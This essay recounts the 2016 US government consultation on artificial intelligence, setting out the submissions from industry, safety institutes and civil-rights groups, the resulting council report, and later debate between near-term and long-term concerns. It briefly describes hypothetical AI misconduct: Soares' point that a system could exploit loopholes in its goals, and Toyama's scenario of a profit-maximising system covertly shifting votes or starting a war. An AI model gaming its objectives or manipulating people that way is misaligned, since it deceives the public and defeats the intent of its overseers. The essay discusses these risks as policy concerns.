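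In Microsoft's answer, its lawyer David Heiner proposed testing new safety-critical systems in stages, as regulators require for new medicines. Boeing, one of the world's largest arms makers, was more worried than either company about general AI. Manuel Beltran, who wrote Boeing's answer, said general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and called for new treaties on autonomous weapons. He reminded officials that a navy drone had strayed towards Washington in 2010 when its safeguards failed. Boeing was studying a separate device that would monitor an aircraft's flight controls and take over if the automatic system behaved incorrectly. Beltran thought no test could prove that a learning system would never do something wrong, so he wanted regulators to license AI much as they license drivers.

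Business groups mostly asked the government to calm people down. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. He thought existing laws covered AI well and warned against "reckless regulatory decisions". The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton blamed "tech billionaires", the media, and entertainment companies for creating hysteria. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid talking about doomsday.

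Day was answering the argument as films present it. In the same collection, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that researchers feared a system would pursue its programmed goal too well, and that their worries had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling.

Business and free-market groups also disagreed with one another. Booz Allen Hamilton wanted approval procedures for AI research modelled on those for experiments on people, which would have been a heavier burden than anything the researchers concerned about extinction requested. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, summarised some of the accident problems that Amodei and colleagues had described a month earlier, and concluded that the government should give companies room to experiment and leave most questions of liability to the courts. MIRI recommended Amodei and colleagues' paper as a reason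 to fund safety research. Officials who accepted all the technical problems in the paper could still be unsure whether to regulate.

### Researchers and institutes

AAAI told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that most people in the field were sceptical about superintelligence, and attributed the alarm to Bostrom's book and to prominent commentators from outside AI. Bostrom, responding on behalf of research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, named people in the field who were worried, including Russell, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Both were partly right, since the survey by Grace and colleagues that year had found wide doubt about an intelligence explosion but also concern about Russell's problem.

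Another society of AI specialists, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, argued that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI both do harm. It said that people who overrate AI use it where it will fail, then turn against the research in disappointment. The group thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

The institutes most worried about extinction did not ask for regulation. Bostrom, at Oxford, said that regulating AI to address long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were far too weak to threaten society. Soares also advised against broad intervention, because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI research could save many lives in the meantime. The Chamber of Commerce gave the government much the same advice about regulation.

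Governments and AI researchers disagreed about research. Soares compared specifying an AI system's goals to writing a tax code. Legislators try to reward useful behaviour, but companies find ways to collect the reward without it. Legislators can still count on some goodwill and common sense, but a machine might lack both and could exploit a loophole much faster.

Soares also answered critics who thought it was too early for such work. Mathematicians developed probability theory long before modern machine learning, and researchers now rely on it for many of the guarantees they can give about learning systems. He hoped that basic theory about how an ideal machine should reason would prove equally useful. The example shows that early theory can help, but people remember probability theory partly because it succeeded, and they have forgotten many theories that never found a use.

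The Future of Life Institute wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related research. Five percent of federal spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 was about $55 million. In another answer, which MIRI reprinted, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre argued that companies would not fund enough of this research themselves. He said that better AI earns money that pays for further AI development, but research on AI's wider consequences brings in no such income.

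The institutes also disagreed with OpenAI about international competition. Goodfellow's group warned that other countries could "out-smart" the United States if they took the lead in AI. Soares and the Future of Life Institute worried that scientists afraid of losing a race would cut corners on safety, and wanted companies and countries to work together.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted much stricter control than the institutes did. He described a social media company in 2032 with a system whose only objective is to maximise profit. The system finds that profits are 0.6% higher under presidents from one party, and that users are slightly more likely to vote for that party if they see more posts from friends who support it, so it changes what people see in five swing states. Toyama also imagined such a system starting a war because war would be profitable.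 He proposed licences for dangerous systems and, for some systems, a record of every decision, like an aircraft's black box.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study technology and society, thought this kind of fear came from misusing the word "autonomous". They pointed out that a robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable route but will never climb the walls, because it has neither the program nor the parts to do so. They also accused AI researchers of overlooking the people who decide what to build and where to use it. That criticism is sound, but hardware and software limits give less protection than they suggest, because a vacuum cleaner can dump its dirt and collect it again without exceeding those limits.

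People who focused on existing systems were just as divided. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, wrote that biased records could lead AI to repeat past discrimination in hiring and policing. It thought independent review might be necessary. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, opposed requiring companies to reveal their algorithms. He thought this would discourage investment without helping consumers, because they could not understand the algorithms.

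More technical knowledge would not have settled this dispute, as a case that the Software & Information Industry Association described to the Office of Science and Technology Policy shows. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission studied scores that car insurers calculated from people's credit histories. The scores predicted insurance risk, but some groups protected by discrimination law had lower scores and paid more. The commission found no equally accurate alternative that hurt these groups less. The association concluded that the scores would probably pass the legal test, yet some states had banned them. People who accepted the commission's findings could still disagree about whether insurers should give up some accuracy to avoid adding to an existing disadvantage.

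### What the council kept and dropped

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* less than twelve weeks after the deadline for answers.

| Proposal | Who made it | The council's response |
|---|---|---|
| A discipline of AI safety engineering | AAAI | Recommended it |
| Ethics teaching for computer scientists | DeepMind | Recommended it |
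| More public data for training AI | Nvidia and others | Recommended it |
| Relying on existing law where possible | US Chamber of Commerce | Made this the starting point for regulation |
| Room to experiment with new products | American Action Forum | Supported test sites for self-driving cars and drones |
| Research on the safety of advanced AI | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | Recommended it without naming a sum |
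| At least 5% of AI funding for safety | Future of Life Institute | Did not adopt it |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | DeepMind | Wanted a national policy consistent with the law of war |
| A permanent body for long-term issues | Huw Price of Cambridge | Asked an existing subcommittee to watch for milestones |
| Possible limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions | AAAI | Did not adopt them |
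| Licences for high-risk systems | Toyama | Did not adopt them |
| Plans for sudden mass unemployment | OpenAI | Promised a separate report on jobs |

The council mostly kept proposals that did not commit anyone to a particular sum of money or a new restriction, regardless of who had made them. It kept AAAI's proposal for engineering discipline and DeepMind's for ethics courses, but left out AAAI's limits on speed and DeepMind's treaty. This may reflect the council's position more than its opinions, since it could not pass laws or sign treaties, and President Obama had a hundred days left in office when it published the report.

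The match between an answer and a recommendation also does not show that one caused the other, because officials had heard many of the same people make the same points at the council's five public workshops. Sometimes the government influenced the answers, as when the Software & Information Industry Association supported its case by repeating the worry of Obama's economists that there was too little AI.

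The National Science and Technology Council connected two groups of critics who had written to it separately by describing fairness and safety as related technical problems. In both cases, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to show that serious failures are unlikely. An AI system that rejects qualified black applicants and a robot that knocks over a vase both do something their designers did not intend. But this description fits only accidental bias. Better testing would not help if an employer knew about the discrimination and accepted it.

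The Trump administration's request for comments ran from 26 September to 26 October 2018, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Officials asked only how to update the research plan, so the fact that they received far fewer responses does not show that people had lost interest.

### Two comparative studies

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed AI researchers and compared their views of AI with the definitions in published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policy documents more often defined AI by comparison with human thought or behaviour. A program that sorts loan applications clearly counts as AI under the first kind of definition but may not under the second, because it does not resemble a human banker. Krafft and colleagues warned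 that policymakers who define AI by its likeness to people may focus too much on imagined future machines and too little on systems already in use.

Governments and researchers may well have defined AI differently, but two of the best-known official reports from 2016 to 2018 paid far more attention to existing systems than to human-like ones. The White House council wrote that there was no single accepted definition of AI and gave examples of different definitions. The House of Lords limited its inquiry mainly to narrow AI. A definition can matter greatly in a law, where it determines which companies must comply, but it is a poor guide to the concerns behind a report.

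Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the White House report with the House of Commons report and the European Parliament's draft on robots. They examined the kind of society each document promoted, the responsibilities it gave government, companies and researchers, and the shortcomings of its recommendations. They found that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic issues, but none offered an overall political vision or long-term strategy. They proposed basing policy on human dignity and creating an international council on AI and data ethics.

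They used "long-term" to mean a plan for the kind of society people want to live in. One of the five authors, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had written in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Floridi and Bostrom could both complain that governments neglected the long term, but they would mean almost entirely different things by it.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

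By 2018 many people described the dispute as one between those who cared about AI's present effects and those who cared about its distant future. Seth Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI mainly for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. He argued that both presentists and futurists would gain if more researchers wanted AI to benefit society. He advised futurists to emphasise near-term problems, since more researchers and officials were interested in them.

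Michael Covington, a retired AI researcher at the University of Georgia, had given the White House an answer that fits Baum's first group. He did not want the government to pick a few urgent questions, because "discoveries can't be made to order". But Baum's other group is too broad to explain much. The Chamber of Commerce and the Future of Life Institute both said they wanted AI to benefit society, but they disagreed about how to achieve that.

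Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. Research that makes present systems more reliable may help with later ones, and decisions made early can be hard to reverse. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) examined the terms themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, and found that people used them for at least four separate questions:

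- Does the concern involve existing AI systems or much more capable ones?
- Will the effects be felt soon or far in the future?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

The answer to one of these questions does not always predict the answers to the others. A biased model that refuses a family a mortgage is an existing system, and the harm is well understood, but the refusal may still leave the family's grandchildren poorer. OpenAI's forecast of mass unemployment was extreme and uncertain, but it did not depend on superintelligence. Toyama's social media company is even harder to classify, because he thought a company's executives could already use the AI of 2016 to shift votes this way, and that only a machine working out the plan by itself was still in the future.

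In 2016, Bostrom, the Association for Computing Machinery's group and the White House council gave roughly the same forecast for advanced AI but disagreed about how to respond, so timing cannot explain their disagreement. Bostrom wrote that AI might not be powerful enough to threaten society "for decades to come". The computing group said superintelligence was decades away, if it came at all, and the council expected general AI to be at least decades away. Bostrom wanted a research programme, the computer scientists wanted to correct the public's fears, and the council wanted the subject to have little effect on policy.

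Attitudes to uncertainty explain more of the difference. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. One will certainly protect 100,000 people from unfair decisions about loans. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people, so on average it saves a million lives. Someone who trusts the calculation will choose the second project. Someone else will object that nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000 chance, and that if the true figure is 1 in 10 million, the project saves only 100 lives on average. They can disagree about this even if they expect general AI in the same year.

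The people who advised the White House agreed that there were decades to spare, but they could still disagree about how to use that time. Because their forecasts were fairly similar, timing mattered less than it otherwise would have.

### Later histories

Burden et al. divide the history of research on AI's existential safety into three eras, over which it grew from early speculation into an academic discipline. The 2016 answers support the view that it had become a discipline by the end. Bostrom could refer officials to technical work at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, and to MIRI's research agenda. He said his group had informally advised DeepMind, OpenAI, the British prime minister's office and IARPA, the American intelligence research agency. But a history of one research field has less room for people outside it, such as the civil rights groups who wrote to the White House that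 summer.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into a community that shares moral convictions and standards of evidence. They concluded that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Members then take the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

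The institutes' answers in 2016, like the lists of global risks, were not independent of one another. The institutes cited one another's papers, and Bostrom advised officials to consult the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded work in the field. These connections don't show whether the concerns were correct, and some organizations outside this community were worried too. Boeing feared general AI for its own reasons, and AAAI wanted safety engineering although it doubted superintelligence.

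Two papers from 2025 differ on whether AI safety narrowed to extinction. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) noticed a tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. They thought this was unfortunate and wanted the term to cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and threats to privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed several hundred research papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* and found that a great deal of safety work dealt with practical problems in existing systems, such as vulnerability to attack. Both findings can be true, because people can describe a field more narrowly than its members work.

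*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics, rather than across the two. Its data begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether an earlier community had split. The answers to the White House suggest that both concerns existed in 2016 but already came largely from separate groups. MIRI and the Leadership Conference wrote about entirely different problems. However, the Future of Life Institute, which was concerned with extinction, wrote about weapons, jobs and explainable decisions as well as advanced AI.

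Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, dated the major change in how AI risk was discussed to 2023. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group in Berlin, he argued that AI executives began to talk about extinction to distract politicians from proven harms and from regulation. Before that, he wrote, policymakers had used "AI risks" to mean proven risks, and US government documents "from 2016" never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI.

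He does not name the documents. If he meant *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known of them, he was wrong, because the council wrote that superintelligent machines could leave people "extinct at worst". His claim better fits the White House report of December 2016, which is about jobs. He was also close to the truth about emphasis. The council's summary covers unfair decisions, unsafe machines, lost jobs, cyberattacks and weapons but not superintelligence, so an official who read only the summary would have missed the passage on extinction.

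The 2016 answers also partly support Kayser-Bril on lobbying. Business groups in 2016 wanted the government to stop people talking about doomsday, so executives who warned of extinction in 2023 were doing something new. This does not establish their motive, and his evidence for it is mostly that the warnings were convenient and that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 then paused. He acknowledges that a secret agreement among them is unlikely. Academics and small institutes had already raised the fear with the White House in 2016, while much of the industry was asking officials to ignore it, so the executives did not invent it.
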